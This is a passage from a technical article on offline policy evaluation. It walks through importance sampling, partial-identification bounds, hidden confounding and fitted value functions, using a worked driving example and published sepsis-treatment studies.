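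Whether such bounds are too wide to use depends on the decision. A company that required 99.5% of encounters to end safely could reject candidate B from this log alone, and one that required 75% could accept it. The drivers' own 98.9% lies inside the range, so we cannot tell from the log whether B would improve on them. Many statisticians have found such bounds too wide to use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that William Cochran tried the idea for surveys in 1953 and abandoned it because the results were so conservative.

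Manski argues that a decision-maker can choose sensibly without first determining which world is real. One rule he favours, *minimax regret*, selects the choice with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best choice available in each world. Keeping the drivers loses at most 0.003, if the shoulder is always safe, while switching to candidate B could lose 0.197, so the rule selects keeping the drivers. The rule takes the fatal world fully into account even if nobody thinks that world likely, which is a reason to look for credible assumptions that would exclude it.

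### Narrowing the bounds with smoothness

Similar situations often have similar outcomes. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turn this idea into a precise assumption. Let μ(x) be the average reward of a given action in situation x, and d(x, x′) a measure of how different two situations are. They assume that

$$|\mu(x) - \mu(x')| \le L\, d(x, x')$$

where L limits how fast the average can change. If drivers took the action in situation x′ but never in x, then μ(x) must lie within L × d(x, x′) of the average recorded in x′. When several recorded situations give such limits, the tightest ones apply.

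The method cannot help with a manoeuvre that never appears in the log. Suppose instead that drivers do use hard shoulders at least 3 metres wide, that 95% of attempts on 3-metre shoulders end safely, and that a candidate would also use 2-metre shoulders. If the safe share changes by at most 0.1 per metre of width, it is between 0.85 and 1 on 2-metre shoulders, 1 being the largest a share can be. For a candidate that used 2-metre shoulders in a fifth of its encounters, the width of the range for its value would shrink from 0.20 to 0.03. Khan and colleagues also consider assumptions about direction. If narrow shoulders are never safer than wide ones, the upper limit on the safe share falls to 0.95.

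The assumption may be false where the evaluator needs it. A car 1.9 metres wide fits on a 2-metre shoulder but not on a 1.8-metre one, so the safe share may drop steeply between those widths. The safe share could be almost the same in records from 3-metre and 4-metre shoulders, which would make L look close to zero. The bounds for a candidate that used 1.8-metre shoulders would then be narrow and badly wrong.

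Khan and colleagues point out that the log can set a minimum for L but no maximum. The recorded averages have to obey the limit, so a large log can show that a value of L is too small for the situations the log covers. In one of their tests, the model fitted to a sample of 1,000 records was compatible with L = 1 in 79% of runs, while the model fitted to 3,000 records never was. But the reward may change faster in the situations without records, and no log of the same kind would reveal this.

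They also tried the method on an hour of Yahoo's front-page log. The site had chosen articles at random, so they could extract the records that would have come from a policy that showed certain users only the more promising half of the articles. They then evaluated candidate policies that would show some of these users the full selection. A model fitted to the extracted records overestimated the candidates' click rates, as the full log confirmed. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than the Manski bounds. With larger values of L, they were wider and consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the full log.

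Khan and colleagues suggest asking how large L could be before the decision would change. In the Yahoo test, one candidate was certain to reach a click rate of 4.5% if L was at most 0.5. People who know the website's users can discuss whether 0.5 is plausible, which is easier than defending a single estimate of the click rate.

Some assumptions narrow the bounds only by taking for granted what the evaluation is meant to test. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) examines the assumption that a treatment never makes anyone worse off. Under this assumption, the lower bound on the average benefit rises to zero, but anyone who doubted that the treatment was harmless would also doubt the assumption.

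### Extrapolation by a fitted model

A fitted value function also relies on an assumption about untried actions, but the assumption is harder to see. Suppose swerving moves the car 3.5 metres to the left and the hard shoulder is 3 metres to the right. An evaluator fits a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes of 0 and 1, to predict safety from sideways movement. One version uses the distance moved in either direction, so the value for the shoulder is 3 metres. Another uses position, with left as positive, so the value is −3 metres.

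| What the model measures | Predicted safe share on the shoulder | 95% interval | Estimated value of candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in either direction | 0.927 | 0.68 to 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Position, left positive | 0.999 | 0.989 to 0.9998 | 0.992 |

Both versions reproduce the recorded shares for braking and swerving exactly, so the log gives no reason to prefer either. They give opposite answers on whether candidate B is better or worse than the drivers, and their intervals for the shoulder do not overlap. Each interval accounts for the small number of swerves, but is valid only if that version's way of measuring movement is correct. A longer log would narrow both intervals, but they would still center on different values.

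A neural network makes many such choices at once, and they are harder to inspect. Sun and colleagues train several models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. They can also set aside part of the log, use its recorded rewards to compute the actual errors, and fit a second model that predicts the size of the error from the disagreement. But these records still come from the behaviour policy. They can show that disagreement is a good guide to error for braking and, with enough examples, for swerving, but they cannot show this for the hard shoulder.

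Levine and colleagues explain that one might expect a larger spread for unfamiliar actions because the data don't constrain the models to make similar predictions there. They say that such uncertainty estimates can be used if they are well calibrated, meaning that the errors are about as large as the stated uncertainty implies. Checking calibration for an action requires outcomes of that action.

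### Why learned policies choose overestimated actions

The discussion so far applies to a candidate policy from any source. A policy trained offline is harder to evaluate, because the training program selected its actions for their high estimated values.

Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the estimate for each is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error and the same standard deviation. A program that picks the action with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 1.54 standard deviations on average. The average excess is 0.56 with two actions and 2.5 with a hundred. The same thing happens with counts. If drivers had tried each of ten manoeuvres ten times, and every manoeuvre was truly safe 90% of the time, there would be a 99% chance that at least one had a perfect record.

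Uneven coverage makes the choice worse. Suppose the ten actions are still equally good, but five have many records and value estimates with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other five have few records and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The action with the highest estimate will be one of the five with few records about 95% of the time. So a program that maximises estimated value tends to favour the actions with the least evidence in the log, unless it is pessimistic in the way the previous section described.

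In methods that train a value function step by step, the error also feeds back into training, because each update uses the program's own predictions for the actions the current policy would choose next. If the program overestimates an unrecorded action, the policy shifts toward that action, and later updates use the inflated estimate. Trying the action would show that it was worse than predicted, but a program trained offline cannot try it.

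Levine and colleagues show this with an experiment on a simulated running robot. The learned policy's performance first improved and then fell sharply as training continued. Larger data sets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that it was not ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises too small a data set. Standard methods can still perform very well if the log contains all actions with equal probability, because no action is then unfamiliar. Levine and colleagues also cite a robot that learned to grasp objects effectively from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice improved it considerably.

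Testing the finished policy on a separate part of the log removes some of the bias. Sampling errors will be different in the new records, so an action that looked good by luck will probably look ordinary. But extrapolation errors will remain. For example, if an evaluator splits the stopped-car log in half and fits the position model to each half, both versions will tend to overrate the shoulder for the same reason.

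### Hidden confounding

An estimate can be misleading even when the log has plenty of records for every action. In a new example log of 1,000 encounters, drivers braked 500 times and swerved 500 times, and 490 of the braking encounters and 495 of the swerving ones ended safely. Candidate A also divides its choices equally between the two actions, so its density ratio is 1 for both. Its estimated value is 0.985, and the log has enough swerves to make the estimate fairly precise.

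Now suppose that the next lane was clear in half of the encounters, that drivers swerved only when it was clear, and that the log does not record this. Candidate A chooses without regard to the gap, so half of its swerves would go into an occupied lane. If those always end in a crash, and braking is equally safe whether or not the lane is clear, A's true value is

$$0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0) \approx 0.74$$

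The gap is a *hidden confounder* because it influenced both the drivers' choice and the outcome but is missing from the log. An evaluator who computes density ratios from the log will not detect this problem, although one could also call it poor coverage, since nobody swerved into an occupied lane. If drivers had occasionally swerved into occupied lanes, every action would have had support in every situation, but the recorded average would still have been too optimistic.

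*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that Manski's original bounds need no assumption about how people chose their actions. Each recorded outcome then counts only for the encounter in which it happened. In the first log, with its 990 braking encounters and ten swerves, the average result of swerving in all encounters is

$$0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times q$$

where q is the share of the braking encounters in which a swerve would have ended safely. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, this average lies between 0.009 and 0.999. The same calculation for braking gives a range from 0.98 to 0.99. Candidate A's value therefore lies between about 0.49 and 0.99. For candidate B, the lower limit drops slightly, from 0.792 to 0.784.

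The balanced log contains fifty times as many swerves, but the range it gives for A is almost exactly the same, from 0.4925 to 0.9925. Better coverage makes an estimate of A's value more precise under the assumption of no hidden common cause, but it does not show that the assumption is true.

Without that assumption, the bounds can never show that one policy is better than another. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* reports that the worst-case range for the gain from switching between two treatment rules always includes zero. This is because the missing outcome in every encounter might have been the same as the recorded one, which would give all policies the same value. The bounds can still rule out extreme claims. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a study of how hospitals assign patients to wards, uses them as the most conservative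 of several methods.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) extends the bounds to sequences of decisions. It finds that the bounds can give a range for the average result among cases that start alike, but usually not among cases that would also develop alike later, because the log does not show how a case would have developed under actions nobody took.

Most analysts allow some hidden confounding, set a limit on it, and see how the answer changes with the limit, without assuming that there is no hidden common cause or accepting these very wide bounds. They start from a model that gives a single answer and relax its more doubtful assumptions. Molinari traces this practice, called *sensitivity analysis*, to several statisticians and economists from the early 1980s onward.

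One common assumption limits how strongly the hidden factor could have affected the drivers' choice. In the first log, one encounter in 1,000 was a failed swerve. Let f be the share of all encounters in which a swerve would fail. Then f multiplied by the drivers' chance of swerving in those encounters is 0.001. If that chance was between half and twice their overall chance of 0.01, it was between 0.005 and 0.02. So f is between 0.001/0.02 and 0.001/0.005, or between 5% and 20%. With the braking rate held fixed, A's value is between about 0.895 and 0.970.

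Within this limit, candidate A is worse than the drivers. For it to be as good, drivers would have to have been about eight times as likely to swerve where swerving would fail as they were overall. Whether this is plausible is a question about drivers. Speed gives a rough comparison, because the log can show how much it affects the choice to swerve, and an unrecorded factor that mattered far more than speed would be surprising. (These figures ignore sampling error, which is large with only one failed swerve.)

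Dominitz and Manski recommend a related approach that limits the difference in outcomes instead. For polls, they cap how far the preferences of people who did not respond may differ from those of people who did. In the stopped-car example, one might assume that the success rate of swerving in the braking encounters was within 0.05 of the recorded 0.9. With the same limit for braking, candidate A's success rate is between about 0.92 and 0.97. They advise trying a series of limits, from none to very strict, so that readers can see which assumption produces which conclusion.

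No method can estimate the right limit from the log alone, because that would require the missing outcomes. Dominitz and Manski note that only assumptions or a different kind of data can help. For the swerves, that data could come from a side camera that records whether the next lane is clear. The recorded situation would then include the gap in that lane, so an evaluator could compare swerves and braking among encounters with the same gap.

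## How reweighting fails as decisions multiply

Reweighting gives the right value on average, however many decisions there are, if the log records everything that affected the drivers' choices and the drivers sometimes took each action that the candidate would take. But the number of records it needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and most methods that slow this growth add their own assumptions or errors.

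### One decision

Statisticians call reweighting *importance sampling*. It multiplies each recorded reward by an *importance weight*, which is the density ratio for the action that was taken. For n records with situations s_i, actions a_i and rewards r_i, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

To see why this is right on average, take one situation s and average over the actions that the behaviour policy might have chosen there:

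$$\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a] = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a]$$

The behaviour policy's probabilities cancel, leaving the candidate's value. An action the drivers never take drops out of the sum on the left, so the estimate for candidate B is 0.792, as if every manoeuvre onto the hard shoulder ended in a crash.

For candidate A, each of the 990 braking records has a weight of about 0.505 and each of the ten swerves has a weight of 50. The estimate is (980 × 0.505 + 9 × 50)/1000, or 0.945, as before. But a method that is right on average can still be far off for any one log. Each safe swerve adds 0.05 to the estimate, and the number of swerves in a log depends partly on chance. If the same drivers had swerved 15 times, 14 of them safely, the estimate would have been 1.19, but a share can't exceed 1.

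Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, separate the two kinds of luck. They show that the average squared error of the estimate is (V₁ + V₂)/n, where

$$V_1 = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_b(a)}\,\sigma^2(a), \qquad V_2 = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_b(a)}\,\mu(a)^2 - V(\pi)^2$$

Here μ(a) is the average reward of action a and σ²(a) its variance. V₁ comes from chance in the outcomes, and V₂ from chance in how often each action turns up. If we take the shares in the log as the true values, V₁ is 2.25 for candidate A and V₂ is 19.6, so the typical error is about 0.15. Dividing by the share of swerves in the log, instead of the drivers' true probability of swerving, removes nearly all of V₂ and reduces the typical error to about 0.05. Oddly, using the true probabilities makes the estimate worse, as Li, Munos and Szepesvári also remark.

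The *effective sample size* summarises how unevenly the weights fall:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For candidate A, the effective sample size is 1,000²/(252.5 + 25,000), or about 40, so the log of 1,000 encounters is roughly as informative as 40 encounters with candidate A driving. The comparison is approximate because the formula ignores the rewards. Forty real runs would give a standard error of about 0.036, slightly lower than the log's, because the swerves that receive most of the weight also have the most variable outcomes.

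The formula also doesn't account for whatever is missing from the log. For candidate B it gives 990, because the braking records all have the same weight and the swerves have none. The average weight is a better warning here, because it should be close to 1 and is 0.8 for candidate B.

### Weights that multiply

When a policy makes several decisions in a row, the evaluator has to reweight whole sequences. The probability of a sequence under the candidate is the probability of the first situation, times the candidate's probability of each action, times the probability that each action leads to the next situation. The behaviour policy's version differs only in the action probabilities, since both policies act in the same world. Everything else cancels, and the weight is

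$$W = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Reweighting doesn't require the evaluator to know how the world responds to actions, which makes it very attractive in medicine. Its drawback is that each trajectory's weight is a product of probability ratios, one per decision, so the weights tend to vary more as the number of decisions grows.

Suppose each record in a log contains 20 decisions, each made by a coin flip between two actions, and the candidate policy always chooses the same action in a given situation. A record matches the candidate on all 20 decisions with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Reweighting gives matching records a weight of 1,048,576 and all others a weight of zero. If each record has a reward of 0 or 1 and the log has a million records, there is a 39% chance that none match, which makes the estimate 0. Each matching record with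 a reward of 1 adds 1.05 to the estimate, so the estimate cannot fall between 0 and 1.05, although the true value lies between 0 and 1.

Closer agreement between the two policies only delays the problem. If the behaviour policy takes the candidate's action 90% of the time, 12% of records match after 20 decisions and 0.5% after 50. At 99% agreement, about 0.5% match after 520 decisions, which is the limit on decisions in the simulated robot tasks mentioned earlier.

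The same thing happens when the candidate also chooses at random. Let m be the average squared weight for one decision under the behaviour policy. Because the average weight is 1, m is above 1 unless the two policies are identical. If m is the same at every step, the average squared weight after H decisions is m^H, and the effective sample size is roughly n/m^H. For a candidate that chooses 60/40 where the behaviour policy chose 50/50, m is only 1.04. After 20 decisions m^H is 2.2, after 100 it is about 50, and after 200 about 2,550.

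Candidate A's m is much worse, at 25.25. If each record contained three such encounters in a row, m^H would be about 16,000, and sixteen logs of 1,000 records would be about as informative as one run of the candidate.

Long sequences also make the weights very skewed. In the 60/40 example, the typical weight after 200 decisions is about 0.02, but a few enormous weights keep the average at 1. Most logs of moderate size contain none of these enormous weights and give an estimate that is too low, while the occasional log that contains one gives an estimate that is far too high.

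### Repairs and what they cost

Reweighting can be improved without any new assumption. Because an action cannot affect an earlier reward, the evaluator can weight each reward by only the ratios up to that point. These *per-decision weights* help when rewards arrive during treatment, as in diabetes care that scores each blood-sugar reading, but not when the only reward is survival at the end.

*Self-normalising* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded rewards, so the impossible 1.19 cannot occur. It also introduces bias, which shrinks as the log grows. If only one record matches, the estimate is that record's outcome. For candidate B, self-normalising gives a misleadingly high 0.990, because it ignores the missing fifth of B's decisions and scores the policy only on its braking.

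*Clipping* puts a ceiling on the weights. With a ceiling of 10 instead of 50 for the swerves, candidate A's effective sample size rises from 40 to 287, and the self-normalised estimate moves from 0.945 to 0.975. But 0.975 is the value of a driver who swerves in one encounter out of six, a policy closer to past practice than candidate A is. Sun and Tang raise the ceiling on the cumulative weight as the number of steps grows, so that records cut into different numbers of steps remain comparable.

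*Doubly robust* estimators combine the weights with a fitted value function q̂. For one decision,

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a) + w_i\bigl(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The first term is the model's prediction, and the second corrects it using the weighted prediction errors in the log. Suppose the model predicts that 99% of braking and 95% of swerving ends safely, which gives an estimate of 0.97 for candidate A. The ten logged swerves went worse than predicted, by 0.05 on average. With a weight of 50 each, they lower the estimate by 0.025, to 0.945.

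The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. If the predictions are perfect, only V₁ remains, because V₂ is zero. In a long sequence, however, the correction at each step is still multiplied by the product of all the ratios so far. By the twentieth decision, the correction may depend on a handful of records, so the estimate becomes the fitted value function plus a lot of noise.

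### Counting visits instead of sequences

A more radical fix drops the product and weights each logged decision by the visit ratio from the concentrability coefficient. This ratio compares how often the same situation and action occur under the candidate policy and in the log.

Suppose a car picks the left or right lane 20 times, the logged driver flipped a coin each time, and the candidate always picks left. Only about one record in a million contains 20 lefts. But if the situation is just the car's current lane, then after the first move the candidate is always in the left lane and choosing left, which is also true of about a quarter of the logged decisions. The ratio for each of those decisions is about 4, compared with about a million for a whole record of 20 lefts, and each record contains about five of them on average.

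This works only if the reward and what happens next depend only on the current lane, the current choice and chance. If a car that has been weaving for a minute provokes the drivers around it, its path matters too. The evaluator could add the path to the description of the situation, but then hardly any two records would share a situation, and the ratio would rise back towards a million. In medicine, the corresponding assumption is that the recorded measurements summarise everything relevant about the patient's history.

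The evaluator also has to infer the visit ratios, since nobody has seen where the candidate goes, and does this by chaining together transitions in the log. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, show that when the value function is a weighted sum of known features, fitting it step by step gives exactly the same answer as estimating a linear model of the transitions and running the candidate in it. They also show how to write that answer as a reweighting of the logged rewards. Because all three methods give the same estimate in this setting, their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

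### The error that no estimator removes

A *minimax lower bound* says how large the error of even the best estimator must be in the worst case that the assumptions allow. For one decision, with average rewards between 0 and R, Li, Munos and Szepesvári prove that the average squared error is at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\max\left(R^2\,\pi(U)^2\,p_U,\ \frac{V_1}{n}\right)$$

where U is any set of actions, π(U) the candidate's probability of choosing from it, and p_U the chance that the log contains none of them. For candidate B and the hard shoulder, p_U is 1 and the bound on the typical error is 0.10, which agrees with the argument from two worlds with the same log. For candidate A the V₁ part matters. It puts the typical error at 0.024 or more, and as the log grows the factor of one quarter disappears. A clever estimator can get rid of V₂, but V₁ contains the ratio of the candidate's probabilities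 to the drivers', and only different data would change that.

They also show that when a log has no more records than the square root of the number of actions, there is a candidate for which every estimator's worst-case error stays above a fixed level. If we treat each sequence of 20 two-way decisions as a separate action and assume no link between the outcomes of different sequences, there are about a million actions, and a log of 1,000 records falls below the threshold of 1,024. Any method that does better must assume some link between those outcomes.

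Duan and Wang make such an assumption, namely that the current situation is a sufficient summary of the past and that the chosen family of functions can represent the candidate's value at every step. With N recorded transitions and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, they find that the smallest achievable error is of the order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2}{N}}$$

apart from constants and terms that fade faster as N grows. Their fitted estimator nearly reaches this limit. The quantity χ² measures the mismatch between the candidate's visits and the log's. If the family of functions is unrestricted, 1 + χ² is the average squared visit ratio, so N/(1 + χ²) is an effective sample size again. It is about N/4 in the lane example. A restricted family can make χ² much smaller, because records of one situation then inform the evaluator about others.

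Exponential growth is therefore avoidable if the evaluator can justify the assumptions, since this formula depends on the square of the horizon. The mismatch stays under the square root for any estimator, so evaluating a candidate policy that spends its time where the log has few records still requires a proportionately larger log.

### Sepsis

Sepsis treatment has been the standard test of these methods since 2018, when Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. Their program clustered patients by their measurements, divided each stay into four-hour steps, and learned which doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal for intensive-care doctors, the study concluded that the program's choices were better on average than human clinicians'. The study used self-normalised importance sampling to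 estimate the gain in survival.

Three of the AI Clinician's five authors had co-written a warning a few months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). Gottesman and colleagues trained their own sepsis policy on the same kind of data and tried to evaluate it. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended at every step. They call this count the effective sample size, but it is the number of non-zero weights, so the weighted formula would give 25 or fewer. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

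The matching patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for the whole group, since a short stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the policy. The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. A self-normalised estimator gave plausible estimates, but it ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, including the clinicians' own. The patients who matched that policy were those whom doctors had left untreated because they were less ill. Gottesman and colleagues advised researchers to inspect the weights and to evaluate policies that leave some choice open and stay close to what doctors already do.

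Some later work follows the last piece of advice directly. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds its candidates from the few treatments that clinicians most often give to similar patients. Reporting the effective sample size has also become more common, and the figures are still small. Sun and Tang took the same intensive-care stays and cut them into steps of different lengths. When they trained and tested policies at the same step length, the effective sample sizes for their main set of policies were these:

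| Length of step | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 |
| 2 hours | 81 |
| 4 hours | 162 |
| 8 hours | 306 |

The test set had roughly 2,750 stays in every case. Longer steps reduced the number of recorded decisions on which the policy and the clinicians could differ, without adding any information about the patients. Sun and Tang also found that the policies with the highest estimated survival, close to 100%, had the smallest effective sample sizes. Choosing the policy with the best estimate would therefore tend to mean choosing the one with the least evidence. To address this, Sun and Tang required a minimum effective sample size, which they had to set by hand.

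*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reports a gain over clinicians of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), on a scale where death counts as −1 and survival as +1. Its doubly robust estimate has an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient carries two-thirds of the total weight. The study limits importance ratios to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of them fell outside that range. A policy trained only to imitate the clinicians did little better, with an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences from the clinicians at each step add up over a stay. At another hospital, the researchers blended the policies with the clinicians' own enough to keep the effective sample size in calibration at or above 10% of the patients. The estimated gain there was smaller, and its interval included zero.

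*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) drew on records from 232 hospitals. It evaluated an hourly rule for starting vasopressin on patients from hospitals outside the training data, which is a strength. The rule would have given the drug to 87% of these patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. Among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 14% started in the hour that the rule chose. The self-normalised estimate favoured the rule by 31 reward points, with an interval from 15 to 52, but the result was no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or changed the weighting of the reward. The main article gives no effective sample size. On The Bottom Line, reviewers note that the researchers truncated some weights in a related analysis of mortality and ask how many, since each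 truncation adds bias.

Weights can be unusable even when the horizon is short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug treatment for 44,894 stroke patients with only two decisions each. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients. The most common of the six treatments was 35 times as frequent as the rarest. Rhee abandoned reweighting and used a fitted value function instead.

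### What a confidence interval covers

An interval can show that an estimate is unreliable when the log contains a fair sample of the large weights. In the vasopressin study, the estimated difference for the 628 patients held back from the original hospitals was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. That interval includes large differences in both directions, so data from those patients could not settle the question.

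The warning fails when the important records are missing or too few. Most of these studies use the *bootstrap*, which draws records from the log at random, with replacement, recomputes the estimate hundreds of times, and reports the spread. If swerving is safe 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that all ten swerves in the stopped-car log end well. Every swerve in every bootstrap sample would then also end well, and the interval would reflect no uncertainty about how safe swerving is. An exact calculation would allow a success rate as low as 69%. In the coin-flip log with no matching record, every bootstrap estimate is zero, so the interval has zero width.

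Intervals also leave out variation from whatever the researchers held fixed. The interval of 0.091 to 0.300 for the language-model policy treats the fitted value functions as fixed, so it excludes the variation from retraining them. The study's second estimator also estimates that the policy improves on clinicians, but it uses the same fitted functions, so its result is weaker support than it appears. *Smart Imitator* reports mortality of 11.87%, plus or minus 0.01, under its best sepsis policy, with an effective sample size of 860. If 860 patients were the only evidence, sampling error would be about 1.1 percentage points, so the reported margin must reflect only a small part of the uncertainty.

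Changing the assumptions behind an estimate can move it outside its original interval. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) applied two estimators to the same sepsis log, a standard one and one that allows for actions that may be missing from the log. For a policy of always giving intravenous fluids, the standard method estimated an organ-failure score (lower is better) of 66.3, with an interval of 63.8 to 68.8. The other method estimated 62.1, with an interval of 60.2 to 64.0, and only this method showed a clear advantage over never giving fluids.

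In Rhee's stroke study, the learned policy's advantage over physicians had a p-value of 0.0002. The reward was based largely on how disabled patients were after three months, which depends heavily on how ill they were when they arrived. When Rhee subtracted the part of the outcome predicted by patients' initial condition, the advantage fell by about three-quarters and the p-value rose to 0.29. Rhee presents the subtraction as a stress test, not an estimate of the treatment's true effect. Still, a result that depends so much on how the reward is defined is poor evidence for changing treatment.

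Sepsis records also have a hidden confounder. Doctors reduce vasopressors when a patient recovers, but also when the family and the medical team decide to stop life-prolonging treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the historical data do not label these decisions. More such records would narrow the confidence interval without removing the resulting bias.

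*EHR-MPC* (2026) argues that agreement between reweighting and simulated patients is stronger evidence than either alone. That is reasonable if the two can fail separately, but a simulator trained on the same records can inherit the same confounding. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that their rule would need randomised trials before bedside use. A related trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The learned rule typically started it at 0.2 and clinicians at 0.37, so the trial will test earlier treatment but not the rule.

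## Why broad data may still not be enough

Fitting a value function may avoid the problem with importance weights, since Duan and Wang's error bound grows with the square of the horizon rather than exponentially, but guarantees of this kind require more than a family of functions that contains the true value function. Without the extra condition, even a large and varied log can be almost useless for evaluating the candidate policy.

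A deliberately broad log often has *feature coverage* but lacks *low shift*. A log has feature coverage if its records vary in every respect that the fitted value function uses, and low shift if its records resemble those the candidate would produce. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, give the example of a program that navigates through space, where coverage requires records from many different places and low shift requires records from the places where the candidate would go.

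### What a fitted value function assumes

Real situations are too numerous to list, so evaluators describe each situation and action by d numbers called *features*. These might be a car's speed and the gap ahead, or the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer. If φ(s,a) is the list of features, a linear value function multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. *Realizability* means that some set of weights θ gives the candidate's true value function Q^π exactly:

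$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

For a single decision, realizability and feature coverage are enough. With n records and d features, ordinary least squares estimates the weights with a squared error on the order of d/n, so the fitted function is accurate even in situations missing from the log.

When a policy makes several decisions in sequence, the evaluator usually works backwards from the last one, using a method called *fitted Q-evaluation*. It first learns to predict the reward of the last decision. For the decision before, it learns to predict the recorded reward plus its own estimate of the reward that would follow if the candidate made the later decisions. It repeats this step back to the first decision. It needs these estimates because the log only records what happened when the behaviour policy made the later decisions.

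The target of each fit therefore depends on an estimate, which is never exactly right. *Bellman completeness* means that the family of functions F can represent the target whatever estimate goes into it:

$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi}f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + f(s',\pi(s'))\mid s,a\right], \qquad \mathcal{T}^{\pi}f \in F \ \text{ for every } f \in F$$

Here s′ is the next situation. Realizability requires this only of the true value function.

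In an invented example, a car following the candidate policy moves from lane 1 to lane 2 and stays there. Every reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true value is 0 everywhere. The only feature is the lane number, and giving it a weight of 0 produces the true value, so realizability holds.

Suppose that chance makes the fitted weight for the last decision 0.01 instead of 0. One decision earlier, a car in either lane is about to be in lane 2, so the target for both lanes is 0.02. The new weight should be 0.02 to fit lane 1 and 0.01 to fit lane 2. Least squares compromises between them according to how many records come from each lane. If we ignore any further chance errors, the result depends on the log as follows:

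| Share of the log in lane 2 | Growth of the error per step | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | about 10,500 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 1.0025 | 0.0105 |

The evenly split log contains many examples of both situations, and neither is more than twice as common under the candidate as in the log. Yet the error grows by a fifth at every step. In the last row, the log resembles what the candidate would do, and the error hardly grows. Counterexamples like this have been known since the 1990s.

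Giving each lane its own weight would fix the problem, because the family could then represent any target. This works whenever there are few enough situations to list. When there are more, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) point out in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* that adding features can also make the problem worse, because the family must then represent the targets that the new functions generate. In the lane example, a family containing only the function 0 is complete, but adding multiples of the lane number makes it incomplete. Steier notes that one can rarely verify completeness in advance.

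### A log that would need ten billion records

Offline evaluation can fail even with broad data, whichever fitting method is used. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) construct an evaluation problem on which every method fails.

In the paper's construction with 20 features and ten decisions, each decision has ten ordinary situations, one special situation and two available actions. From a special situation, both actions lead to the special situation at the next decision. From an ordinary situation, the first action also leads there, while the second leads to the matching ordinary situation at the next decision. The candidate policy starts in the special situation, so it stays in special situations whichever actions it chooses.

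Each pair of an ordinary situation and an action has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for every other such pair. The special situation has the value 1/√10 (about 0.316) in each of the first action's ten features. The log contains all 20 ordinary pairs equally often at every decision, but it never contains the special situation.

Statisticians measure feature coverage by the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the log, where φ is a record's feature vector. This eigenvalue shows how much the records vary in the direction where they vary least. Here it is 1/20, which is the highest value possible with 20 features if no feature vector has a norm above 1.

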